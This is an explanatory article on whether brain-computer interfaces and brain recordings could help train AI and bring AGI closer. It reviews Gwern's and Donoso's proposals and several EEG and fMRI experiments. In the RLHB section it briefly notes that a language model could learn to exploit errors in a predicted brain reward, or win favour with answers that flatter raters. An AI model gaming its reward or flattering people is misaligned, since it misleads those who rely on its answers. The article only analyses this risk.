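# Could brain-computer interfaces and deep learning bring artificial general intelligence closer?

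## What the claim is and what it depends on

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or does both. Some BCIs are electrodes that a surgeon places in or on the brain; others are caps that people wear. *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 review for clinicians by Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, dates the term to 1973 and notes that most studies have aimed to restore movement or communication to patients.

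In deep learning, the technique behind current AI, developers train large artificial neural networks on examples until they perform a task well. The largest networks, called foundation models, learn from broad data such as text, images and code and can then be adapted to many tasks. Some writers think brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) could speed up this work and bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Critics respond that brain recordings are too coarse and too scarce to matter, and that spending the same money on text and computing power produces more progress.

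### What the devices measure

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and no method comes close to recording them all. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by the same electrical activity, and the skull distorts these fields far less than it distorts the voltage. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, because active regions draw in more of it. An intracortical array is a set of electrodes inside the cortex, the brain's outer layer, close enough to some neurons to detect their spikes.

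The figures below come mainly from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) and *Linguistics and human brain* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026). The best case for MEG comes from *Reliability and signal comparison of OPM-MEG, fMRI & iEEG*.

| Method | What it measures | Resolution in space | Resolution in time | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | 1 cm or worse (millions of neurons) | Milliseconds | No |
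| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Under 1 cm; 2–3 mm at best | Milliseconds | No |
| fMRI | Oxygen in the blood | Usually a few mm; 1 mm in finer scans (tens of thousands of neurons) | About 10 seconds | No |
| Intracortical array | Spikes of nearby neurons | Single neurons, in a tiny patch | About a millisecond | Yes |

fMRI is slow, which is a serious problem for training a language model on scans. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image. Electrode arrays are fast enough but record from very few neurons. The Utah array, the standard device in human research for years, typically has 96 electrodes and often distinguishes well under 150 neurons. Surgeons can also lay electrodes on the surface of the cortex, a method called electrocorticography (ECoG). It gives a much cleaner signal than EEG, but Jain and colleagues estimate that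 around 500,000 neurons contribute to an ECoG recording.

Few people would think of a room-sized fMRI scanner as an interface, and clinical definitions of a BCI also require the computer to respond in nearly real time. Training AI does not require a fast response, since recordings can be used years after they are made. Much of the evidence about brain data and AI therefore comes from laboratory scanners, and a good result in a scanner does not show that a headset or an implant could supply the same signal from thousands of people.

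### How a network learns, and what counts as AGI

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. In training, the network receives an example and produces an output, and a program measures how far that output is from a target. Whatever supplies the target is called the training signal. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The network gains its abilities through these small corrections, repeated over a huge number of examples.

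A language model's first training target is the next piece of text. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the usual sequence as pre-training on a vast body of data, then further training on selected examples, then adjustment to human ratings of the model's answers. A brain recording can serve as an additional target. A person looks at a picture in a scanner, the network processes the same picture, and the error grows when the network's internal activity differs from the person's brain activity. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of how neuroscience could make AI safer, classes this as process supervision, which means training a model on how people reach an answer as well as on the answer.

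There is no agreed test for AGI. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) complain that the field lacks a clear framework for measuring progress and that this ambiguity feeds subjective claims. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and proposes giving AI systems the cognitive tests that psychologists give people, then scoring them from 0 to 100 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from full AGI, which extends to exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories (interview covered in The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*).

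All of these definitions concern what a system can do, so a network whose activity comes to resemble a brain's is closer to AGI only if it also performs better.

### Three ways neurotechnology could help

"BCIs will speed up AI" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the others.

The most direct proposal, the training-data route, is to train AI models on brain recordings alongside text and images. This requires many brain recordings from people as they do the things that AI developers want their models to do.

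A second proposal is for neuroscientists to use recordings as scientific evidence of how the brain computes, and for engineers to build the same methods into software. This reverse-engineering could succeed with far less data, and the data could come from mice or flies, because a method only has to be discovered once. There is some historical support for this approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* describes how the perceptron, a learning machine from 1958, drew on the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neural pathways strengthen with use, and how image-recognition networks follow a simplified model of the visual cortex based on experiments on cats. But backpropagation, which made deeper networks trainable, did not come directly from neuroscience.

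There is also a theoretical reason to hope that the brain's methods are compact. In a section of *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador observes that listing every connection in a human brain could take as much as 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 125,000 gigabytes, whereas the human genome holds roughly one gigabyte. The genome must therefore encode general rules for growing the connections rather than a list of them, and rules of that size might be discoverable. But Zador is wary of copying the brain part by part, because an engineer who copied a car without knowing what tyres are for might reproduce every groove of the tread in steel. He would rather imitate the order in which evolution built up abilities, starting with perception and movement.

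The remaining possibility is that BCIs make human researchers more capable, and the researchers then build AGI sooner. This enhancement route doesn't require any network to learn from the brain. The definition that Jain and colleagues adopt lists "enhance" among the purposes of a BCI, but nearly all experience with BCIs so far is medical, and *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay in favour of AI-driven implants for patients, deliberately sets "speculative enhancement" aside. An implant has to do much more to be useful to a healthy researcher, who already has a keyboard, a voice and an AI assistant, than to a person who cannot speak. Even if it let the researcher type faster, it would help little unless typing speed had been holding the research back.

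### Five steps for the training-data route

The training-data route has attracted the most detailed proposals, from a 2018 suggestion to Donoso's paper of 2026. For it to bring AGI closer, five things must hold:

1. Brain recordings hold useful information that behaviour does not show.
2. Devices can collect enough of it.
3. Networks can learn from it.
4. The gain beats what the same money buys in text, computation or human feedback.
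5. The gain arrives before developers build AGI without it.

If any one of these steps fails, the route fails. Each of the eight cases below tests at least one of these steps, or else the reverse-engineering or enhancement route.

The argument for hidden information starts from the near-truism that brain activity contains at least as much information as what people deliberately write or say, since their words originate in that activity. Donoso adds the hypothesis the argument depends on, that recordings of brain activity also contain information the writing leaves out. This does not follow from the first claim, because a scan is a partial and noisy measurement of the activity. It might capture only what the text already gives, or miss the same things the text misses.

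*NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests several areas where the hidden part might be worth having: moral judgements, which are hard to label; skills that people cannot explain, such as avoiding an accident while driving; the intermediate stages of a plan; and motives that differ from outward behaviour. These are plausible candidates, but brain data would have to compete with richer kinds of behavioural data as well as with ordinary text. Researchers already collect people's judgements of which pictures are alike, track their gaze, and ask them to click on the parts of an image that matter. Models trained on such similarity judgements, which can be collected without a brain scanner, have coped better with unfamiliar kinds of images.

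Because brain recordings are noisy, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* recommends collecting at least tens of hours from each person, and ideally hundreds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, public fMRI datasets typically stop at 10 to 20 hours per person, and the most intensive reach 200. They give $1,000 an hour as a common operating cost, so recording one volunteer for 200 hours would cost $200,000. EEG costs only $50 to $200 an hour, but each reading blurs together the activity of millions of neurons.

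More money would not remove the trade-off between detail and coverage, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider fundamental. They expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. Optical methods can track up to a million neurons at once in animals, but they often depend on genetic engineering and are not currently viable in people. Donoso is more hopeful about data volume, arguing that wearable and implanted devices will spread and that laboratories increasingly share their data in standard formats. Both views can be right, since the training-data route may not need every neuron, though how much coverage it does need is an open question.

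Even if brain recordings are plentiful and contain the relevant information, a network still has to extract it. In EEG, an eye blink can produce a signal 10 to 100 times larger than the brain's own. Brains also differ, so a pattern in one person has to be matched to its counterpart in another before a model can learn from both. Any additional training target can change how a network generalises, so an experimenter who adds brain data and sees better scores should check that scrambled recordings, or recordings paired with the wrong pictures, do not produce the same benefit.

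*NeuroAI for AI Safety* says brain data could be better than behavioural data in two situations: when behaviour cannot supply the information at all, or when brain data provides more bits per dollar. It cites an estimate that speech conveys about 39 bits per second, and another that a wide range of overt behaviour conveys at most about 10. One decoding experiment it surveys recovered text from fMRI at roughly 7 bits per second. At $1,000 an hour for scanning, that is about 25 bits per dollar. A worker paid $20 an hour, whose choices or keystrokes conveyed 10 bits per second, would supply 1,800 bits per dollar.

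The comparison is lopsided, but it is also slightly unfair. Decoding rates measure how well a computer recovers something the experimenter can already check, such as the text a person heard or the letter they meant to type. The training-data route is a bet that recordings also contain useful information that isn't already known from other sources, and no one has a price per bit for that information. The bits-per-dollar argument is therefore strong against using scanners for typing but weaker against using them to record, for example, a rater's uncertainty about two answers. Human ratings are already expensive, and Donoso argues that putting EEG headsets on the raters would add little to the cost.

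The last step, timing, depends on how fast AI advances without brain data. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Almost none of that ability came from brain data. General-purpose models learn from text, code, images, sound and human ratings. As Donoso acknowledges, their training never uses neuroimaging.

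In the interview that The Decoder covered, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If those dates are right, a recording programme that began now and took five years to produce useful results would be too late to contribute to minimal AGI, though it might still contribute to full AGI.

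## Proposals to train AI on brain recordings

In *WBE and DRL* (short for "whole brain emulation" and "deep reinforcement learning"), Gwern (2018) set out the case for using brain recordings to train AI. Gwern credits the idea to the Reddit commentator starspawn0, whose post "A possible unexpected path to strong AI (AGI)" had appeared about a year earlier.

At the time, people who wanted to build a mind usually had one of two plans. Most deep learning researchers started with random weights and let a network learn everything from examples. Supporters of whole brain emulation wanted to scan nearly every neuron in a particular brain and run a detailed model of it on a computer. Gwern considers this a false choice, because engineers can keep ordinary networks and use brain recordings as extra guidance. The aim is to capture whatever human brains have in common that makes them good at learning.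 A network trained this way would not acquire anyone's memories or personality.

The simplest proposal uses people's gaze instead of brain recordings. Drivers look at the parts of a scene that matter, so a network that learns to predict where they look does not have to work out what is important by itself. More ambitiously, a developer could give a network EEG from listeners as an extra description of a piece of music, or use fMRI to push a network towards the brain's division into specialised regions. Gwern presumes that this organisation is related to people's ability to learn from a few examples.

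### The brain as a teacher

Gwern compares the idea to knowledge distillation, a common way of training a small network (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher). Suppose the teacher is given a photograph of a husky and assigns 70% to "husky", 28% to "wolf" and 2% to everything else. The student can learn from these percentages that huskies look much more like wolves than like buses, which it couldn't learn from the label "husky" alone. Engineers can also train the student to match the teacher's internal layers, which gives it even more information from each picture. In brain imitation learning, the teacher is a person, and the person's brain activity takes the place of the internal layers.

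But distillation works under much better conditions. An engineer can read every unit in a teacher network exactly and run the teacher on a million pictures overnight. A brain scanner gives a noisy average over tens of thousands of neurons, and volunteers get tired, which limits how much data it can collect. The success of distillation is therefore evidence that a teacher's internal states are useful for training a student network when they can be measured precisely, but it doesn't show how much of that benefit would remain with brain recordings.

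A 2023 forum post suggested a cheap way to test the idea without brain recordings. A researcher would distil one artificial network (the teacher) into another (the student), but give the student only a noisy, compressed version of the teacher's internal activity, roughly like what an electrode array records from a brain. If the student gains nothing from this data, there is little reason to expect it would gain from similarly degraded recordings of a human brain.

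That post proposed a bolder next step. Surgeons would implant electrodes in volunteers, preferably ones that barely penetrate the brain. Researchers would use the recordings to work out how the brain's regions connect, build a network with a module for each region, and train each module to reproduce its region's activity. Brains are full of feedback loops, which make artificial networks difficult to train from scratch. The recordings would give each module its own target, which the writer expected to keep training stable. Unlike Gwern, the writer hoped for a passable copy of a specific person, and thought that this would amount to AGI. The post also lists two problems: some of the interesting parts of the brain lie underneath others, and some of what the brain does, such as memory and learning, is dynamic. The writer thought that a human-level network would be very useful even without long-term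 memory. The post reported no results, and the plan needs far better coverage of the human brain than any implant provides.

### Gwern's recipe

Gwern's own sketch is for image recognition and could use an ordinary scanner. It has five steps:

1. Show the same set of pictures to many people and record each person's brain activity.
2. Take a single network, the seed, and pick one person's recordings.
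3. Run the pictures through the network and measure how far its internal activity is from that person's.
4. Adjust the seed's weights slightly to shrink the gap.
5. Repeat with the next person, and keep going through the whole group.

The essay calls this "MAML-style", after model-agnostic meta-learning, a method for training networks that adapt quickly. In MAML, a program makes a temporary copy of the seed for each task and trains it on that task for a few steps. It then changes the seed so that future copies will learn faster. In Gwern's version, each person is a separate task. The seed has to be a good starting point for matching every brain, though it needn't match any one perfectly, so it should retain what the brains share and discard individual quirks. The hope is that such a network would need fewer examples than a standard one to learn something new later.

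The third step is hard because the units of a network do not correspond to particular points in a scan. One alternative in the essay avoids having to match them by comparing distances between responses. If a volunteer's brain responds similarly to a husky and a wolf, but very differently to a husky and a bus, the program penalises the network whenever its responses put the husky closer to the bus than to the wolf. Gwern also suggests using brain activity to choose between network designs and directly as a reward, especially for things that people find hard to label, such as fairness or a feeling of safety.

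### Why imitation might arrive before emulation

Emulating a brain requires scanning all of it and then running the result, which takes a lot of computing power even by optimistic estimates. A network that uses brain recordings only to guide its training doesn't need a full scan or that much computing power. Because deep learning had already achieved much by 2018 without brain recordings, Gwern thought it quite plausible that a network trained to imitate brains would reach AGI long before anyone emulated a brain.

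This is a good argument for preferring imitation to emulation, but not for preferring it to ordinary deep learning. If deep learning is powerful without brain data, as the argument assumes, it may also reach AGI without brain data. Gwern acknowledged that the approach was highly marginal and did not necessarily hold the record on any task, and suspected that a more straightforward method with far more data usually works. Gwern recommended that more people think about the idea, but told readers not to rush out and use it.

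Gwern was impressed that the early prototypes worked at all. Without seeing them, one would naturally have guessed that EEG data could teach a network nothing about music or pictures that it couldn't learn more easily by itself. Gwern also expected the supply of data to grow quickly as brain imaging improved and virtual-reality headsets with eye tracking reached perhaps millions of players.

Gwern has kept a reading list on the subject since then, the "brain imitation learning" directory, with entries as recent as 2026. Some newer entries, including 2023 work by Muttenthaler and colleagues on similarity judgements, are about learning from human behaviour. The suspicion in the essay about simpler methods has held up well so far, since today's general-purpose models are trained without brain data.

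### Donoso's argument for hidden information

Donoso proposes adding brain recordings to the training those general-purpose models already receive. The proposal uses three symbols. B(t) is a person's brain activity over time. A(t) is everything the person observably does, such as speaking, writing or clicking on a rating. B\*(t) is the part of B(t) that a scanner or headset can record.

Every voluntary action originates in the brain, so Donoso treats A(t) as a projection of B(t). A projection loses information. Different brain states can lead to the same click, just as objects of different shapes can cast the same shadow. In principle, someone with unlimited recordings and a perfect decoder could reconstruct every sentence used to train a language model, but those sentences already exist and are much cheaper to collect. The hidden information that the proposal depends on is the part of B\*(t)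 that lies outside A(t).

The most convincing version of the proposal uses brain recordings to measure how confident raters are. Two people might compare a pair of chatbot answers and both click on the first, although one is certain and the other almost chose the second. If EEG detects the difference in their brain activity, a developer could give the confident rating more weight. However, A(t) includes more than the click. The hesitant rater would probably take longer, and would probably admit to being unsure if the screen offered a confidence slider. A brain recording is worth its cost only if it adds information that these cheaper clues don't provide.

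Donoso groups the weaknesses of current models into fragile perception, imperfect alignment with human values, limited reasoning and planning, and shallow concepts. For each, the paper lists brain regions whose activity might help. It covers values and reasoning in the most detail, because developers already pay heavily for human input at those stages of training, and a small amount of brain data might help a lot there.

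Donoso works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, and the paper ends by suggesting that perhaps we should start building neuroimaging platforms alongside data centres. A neurotechnology company could benefit if AI developers took this advice. The argument should still be judged on its merits, but the affiliation is a reason to look closely at the paper's optimistic assumptions about cost and supply.

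### Adding a brain signal to human ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Donoso proposes adding a brain signal to the score and calls the result reinforcement learning from human brain (RLHB). Training would raise this quantity:

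J(θ) = E[ r<sub>φ</sub>(x, y) + α B<sup>valuation</sup>(x, y) − β log( π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- J(θ) is the overall score, and θ stands for the weights of the language model.
- x is a prompt from a dataset D, and y is an answer that the model writes. E means the average over such prompts and answers.
- r<sub>φ</sub>(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer, and φ stands for the reward model's weights.
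- B<sup>valuation</sup>(x, y) is a number computed from activity in brain regions that respond to value, such as the ventral striatum.
- α sets how much the brain signal counts.
- π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) is the same probability for a fixed reference model.
- β sets the penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

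Without the α term, this is standard RLHF. To illustrate the term's effect with invented numbers, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference model gives each half the time. The reward model scores the first answer 2.0 and the second 1.8. The brain signal is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. Let α be 0.4 and β be 0.1.

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
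| Reward model's score | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Brain signal times α | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Final probability without the brain signal | 88% | 12% |
| Final probability with the brain signal | 12% | 88% |

With this kind of objective, each answer's probability at the optimum is proportional to its reference probability multiplied by e<sup>score/β</sup>. The totals differ by 0.2, and dividing by β = 0.1 gives 2, so the modest brain signal reverses the outcome of the ratings and makes the better answer e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

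Whether that is an improvement depends on what the signal measured. The raters may have clicked in a hurry and actually preferred the second answer, or the second answer may have flattered them and the ventral striatum responded to the flattery. Donoso argues that some valuation happens automatically, which gives brain data a degree of objectivity that ratings lack. This could be a disadvantage for alignment, because developers generally want a model to follow people's considered judgements, and a deliberate rating may be closer to those than an automatic response.

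Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is also difficult, as Donoso acknowledges. Novelty, salience and effort all affect the regions in question, so Donoso recommends recording signals for these as well and controlling for them. This is sensible, but it requires fMRI of several deep regions at once, and the cheap EEG headsets that make the proposal affordable record mainly from the cortex.

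Most of the brain signals in the formula would be predicted rather than recorded, because during training the language model writes huge numbers of answers that no person reads. Another network would have to estimate how a rater's brain would have responded, using recordings from the limited set of answers that raters did read. If its estimates are consistently wrong, training will push the language model towards answers that exploit the error. Ordinary reward models already have this problem, and RLHB would add a second, noisier predictor.

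Some other uses Donoso mentions look safer. A developer could weight the ratings by signs of confidence, so that a doubtful rating counts for less but the brain signal never overrides it. Signs of surprise could help identify answers worth checking again.

### Adding a brain signal to reasoning

The second method concerns chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before giving its answer. Donoso calls it chain of thought from human brain (CoTHB). People would work through reasoning problems while a scanner recorded them, and training would raise this quantity:

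J(θ) = E[ r<sub>ψ</sub>(x, h, z) − β log( π<sub>θ</sub>(z | x, h) / π<sub>ref</sub>(z | x, h) ) − γ B<sup>execution</sup>(x, h, z) ]

Here x is the problem, h is the reasoning so far, and z is a possible next step. E is now the average over problems and partial solutions from a dataset D of reasoning steps, and over the next steps the model proposes. The reward model r<sub>ψ</sub>, with weights ψ, has learned from people's choices which steps they prefer. J(θ), β and the two probabilities have the same roles as before, but the probabilities are now for z given x and h.

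B<sup>execution</sup> is a number computed from activity in brain regions involved in controlling thought, such as the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A high value is supposed to mean that the step seems unreliable, and the weight γ determines how heavily this counts against the step. If nearly every available step gets a large penalty, the model could go back and try a different line of reasoning.

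People can spend days on a hard problem, but scanning sessions are short. Donoso suggests dividing long problems into brief ones and recording those, and accepts that what the model learns from them might not transfer to long problems. A volunteer's doubts about a step are also useful only where the volunteer is a good judge. In mathematics and programming, AI already does work that most volunteers could not follow, and a computer can often check the proof or run the code. CoTHB would be more useful for problems that computers can't check in this way and that people still judge better than models do, such as whether a plan will upset someone.

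Donoso's paper presents both methods as a high-level framework and contains no experiments. It also does not say how much brain recording the methods would need to improve a large model without overfitting to the peculiarities of the few people in the dataset. No scaling law for brain data exists to answer this, and Donoso says the available results are not enough to establish one.

Donoso thinks brain data might, but is not guaranteed to, bring models closer to "functional" AGI, which performs like a knowledgeable person across a wide range of tasks. The argument is that if people can do something models cannot, the ability must exist somewhere in the brain, so the brain is a natural place to look for it. That is true, but the ability may depend on the connections between individual neurons, which neither EEG nor fMRI can detect.

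### What experiments with EEG rewards have found

Using brain activity as a reward is a much older idea than either proposal suggests. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. Normally a programmer writes a rule for the reward or a person types it in. *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals* (Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez, 2010) instead took the reward from the brain activity of a person watching the robot. When people see a machine make a mistake, their EEG shows a characteristic response, called an error-related potential, within about half a second. The researchers could distinguish different sizes of error from a single response, and showed that a learning algorithm could use these signals to learn new tasks similar to the original one.

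*Robot Learning and Control Using Error-Related Cognitive Brain Signals* (Iturrate Gil, 2014) extended the method to twelve people and three machines: a cursor on a screen, a simulated robot arm and a real one. The watcher knew which target the machine should reach, and the machine had to learn it from the watcher's EEG. The decoder judged just under three-quarters of individual moves correctly. Even so, in runs of 100 moves the machines reached their targets 12 or 13 times on average, compared with about twice for random movement. The decoder's errors partly cancel out when the machine can repeat a move.

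But these problems were tiny. The simulated arm had 13 positions and four possible moves. Iturrate Gil found that because EEG conveys so little information per minute, learning time grows exponentially with the size of the space the machine has to learn. The solution was to calculate the best route to each possible target in advance and use the brain signal only to identify the right target, which cut learning from tens of minutes to as little as half a minute. This made the system far more practical, but the skill was now in the software, and the person's brain selected from behaviours the machine already had.

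In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) tried a harder task in simulation, in which a robot arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without hitting four other objects. A decoder used EEG to estimate the probability that a person had perceived an error. The arm's reward was one minus that probability, combined with rewards for success and penalties for collisions. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the EEG-based reward. It succeeded in 0% with only the success rewards and collision penalties, and in 54% when Kim added detailed, hand-designed guidance about the best path to them.

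That is a large gain over the sparse reward, achieved with decoders that were mostly 70 to 90% accurate. But Kim replayed EEG from a public dataset in which 12 people had watched a different robot, so the recordings could not contain any reaction to the simulated arm's movements. Any useful information about when the arm had gone wrong must have come from the simulation. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn from a reward as noisy as EEG, but it cannot show that the watchers' brains held information the programmer lacked.

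In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of Donoso's idea with a modern generative model. They recorded ten healthy volunteers with 64-channel EEG caps. In each of 130 trials, a volunteer read a prompt, saw an AI-generated image and pressed a button to say whether the image was satisfactory. The best decoder predicted these responses with 80.68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It used only the EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press, to reduce the risk of picking up the hand movement.

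Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder in a feedback loop. A person looks at an image, and if the EEG suggests dissatisfaction, a multimodal AI model criticises the image and rewrites the prompt. The image generator then tries again, up to five times. Results improved with all seven generators that the team tried. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 65% for the first attempt to 92% for the last. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model, it rose from 3% to 28%.

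Donoso cites this study as possible early evidence for using brain signals in alignment, but the evidence is weaker than the reported numbers make it look. The EEG served only as a signal to try again, and no model's weights changed, so no model learned from it. Zhang and colleagues compared the final image with the first image, and did not test a loop that rewrote the prompt without EEG. They argue that the steady improvement from one attempt to the next shows that the EEG was guiding the process. But the images would probably have improved steadily even if the decoder's output had been random, because the AI model that rewrote the prompts was given both the image and the original request, with instructions to fix any mismatch.

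### Cheaper than behaviour, or richer

Donoso accepts the criterion in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that brain data is worth using when it costs less than behavioural data or holds information that behaviour cannot reveal. The experiments with EEG rewards provide evidence for judging the two proposals on both conditions.

A button is much cheaper than EEG and conveys more information. If satisfied and dissatisfied responses are equally common and the decoder makes both kinds of error equally often, an accuracy of 80.68% conveys about 0.29 bits per image, while pressing a button conveys one bit. EEG makes sense for people who cannot press a button. Zhang and colleagues have these users in mind, particularly people with the paralysing disease ALS. EEG may also make sense when judgements come so quickly that pressing buttons would interrupt the task, which is why Kim uses it with robots. People who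 rate chatbot answers are not usually in either situation.

Donoso replies that those raters would keep clicking and the headset would be an inexpensive extra. The equipment may well be inexpensive, but raters' time is expensive, and in the experiments with twelve people and three machines, training the decoder took 25 minutes per person on average. That is about a fifth of a two-hour session, which the rater could have spent rating. To be worth using, the EEG would need to improve the model more than those additional ratings would.

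The other half of the criterion is more favourable to brain data in theory, but nobody has tested it properly with rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained their decoder to predict the button press, so its accuracy measures how well EEG recovers what the button already supplies. In Donoso's terms, they recovered part of A(t) from B\*(t). They also discarded every trial in which a volunteer rated the same image differently the second time, because they wanted clear signals of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a brain recording would have the best chance of adding information to the button press in these uncertain cases.

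A better test would measure whether EEG helps predict what a rater will think after an hour's reflection, controlling for the original rating, the time it took and the rater's stated confidence. Moral judgement would be a natural area for such a test. One attempt to fine-tune language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions found no benefit, though the dataset may have been too small to show one.

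Gwern's proposal for images has to meet the same standard. Brain recordings would have to improve networks more than people's similarity judgements already do, or match that improvement for less money.

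## Training vision and decision models on brain recordings

Most experiments on brain imitation learning so far have involved recognising objects in photographs, because photographs suit this kind of test. Volunteers can view thousands of them in a scanner, the images already have labels, and it is easy to count a network's mistakes with and without the brain data.

### Weighting photographs by brain activity

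In *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2018) used fMRI recordings that a Berkeley laboratory had made while one person looked at 1,386 photographs. They trained simple yes-or-no classifiers to detect animals, people, buildings and food in the photographs. The brain data affected only the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. After training, the classifiers worked from the photographs alone.

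The method has two stages. In the first, a program learned to tell from activity in seven regions of the visual cortex whether the person was looking at, say, an animal. For each training photograph it produced a probability, c, between 0 and 1. Photographs with a high c tended to show one animal clearly. In the second stage, Fong and colleagues trained the image classifier and made mistakes more expensive on photographs with a high c:

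Standard loss = max(0, 1 − z)

Weighted loss = max(0, (1 − z) × (1 + c))

z measures how right the classifier is about a photograph. It is negative when the answer is wrong and above 1 when the answer is comfortably right. Suppose a photograph of a lion has a z of 0.2 and a c of 0.9 from the brain data. The standard loss is 0.8, and the weighted loss is 1.52. For a half-hidden cat with the same z and a c of 0.1, the weighted loss is 0.88. Training therefore puts more weight on classifying the lion correctly.

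The weights improved accuracy in all four categories. The gain was large when the classifier used HOG features, an older hand-designed description of the edges in a picture. It was smaller, but still statistically significant, when the classifier used the output of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. Fong and colleagues suggest that AlexNet's features may already contain some of what the brain data adds. If so, the benefit should shrink further with today's much better networks.

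The content of the recordings probably mattered, because weights from a brain region that responds to bodies helped most with people and animals, and weights from a region that responds to places helped with buildings. These differences count against the possibility that larger penalties for mistakes helped regardless of brain activity, which was a concern because the team kept the classifier's general penalty setting fixed. However, a volunteer might have been able to supply the same content without a scanner, by rating how clearly each photograph shows an animal. Fong and colleagues adapted their loss from earlier work that took its weights from people's behaviour, but they compared the brain weights with no weights rather than with behavioural ones.

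### The EEG result that depended on the order of the pictures

A year earlier, Spampinato and colleagues had reported a far more dramatic result with EEG. They showed six people 50 pictures from each of 40 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. From less than half a second of EEG, their network named the picture's class with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The earlier work they compared themselves with had reached 29% on 12 classes. They then trained an image-recognition system to reproduce the features the network had extracted from the EEG, and presented this as the first computer vision driven by brain signals.

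Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, traced the high accuracy to the order of the pictures. Each person had seen all 50 pictures of one class in a single 25-second block, then a blank screen for ten seconds, then the next class. EEG contains slow changes unrelated to the pictures, so every block has its own background signal. Spampinato and colleagues had divided the recordings from each block between the training data and the test data, so their network could name the class of a test recording by recognising its block.

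Li and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They recorded a new volunteer looking at the same pictures in mixed order. Every classifier they tried fell to chance.
- They relabelled the mixed-order recordings by block instead of by picture, although each block now contained many classes. Accuracy rose to about the level seen in the original data.
- They gave the classifiers a single instant of the original EEG, chosen at random while the picture was on the screen. Three of the four classifiers still scored above 90%. The brain's response to a picture develops over hundreds of milliseconds, so one random instant should not say nearly that much about it.
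- They filtered the slow changes out of the original recordings. Accuracy fell from roughly 93% to roughly 32%.

Another of their tests kept whole blocks out of the training data, and accuracy again fell to chance. This result is less convincing than it looks, because each person had seen each class in only one block. The network therefore had to recognise a class from other people's recordings, which is hard even without a timing problem. The mixed-order recordings also came from only one volunteer.

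The most important finding for AI is that the image-recognition system worked as well or better when Li and colleagues replaced the EEG features with random codes. Any gain from the extra training target therefore did not come from the brain recordings.

Spampinato's group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They argued that showing each class in a block produces a cleaner signal, and that rapidly mixing classes suppresses the brain activity a classifier needs. They also argued that the background signal stays similar for seconds rather than minutes. When they repeated the relabelling test with their own recordings, timing inflated accuracy by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in the critics' data.

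Their objection to the mixed-order test is fair, because one volunteer's failure under demanding conditions does not show that EEG contains no information about pictures. The argument about seconds and minutes is much weaker. A new picture appeared every half second, so many test recordings were made within about a second of a training recording. A background signal that lasts a few seconds is long enough to link them. A lower estimate of the inflation also does not explain why random codes worked as well as EEG.

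After the exchange, the two groups still disagreed about the size of the bias. Mixing the classes from the start would probably have prevented the argument. As things stand, the 82.9% figure can't be used as evidence that brain data improves computer vision.

### Robustness from mice and monkeys

Learning from a brain might make a network more robust as well as more accurate. Image networks can fail badly on grainy or distorted pictures in which people and animals still recognise objects. They are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, pictures that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives the wrong answer. If this fragility comes from the way networks represent pictures, training them to represent pictures more as a brain does might help.

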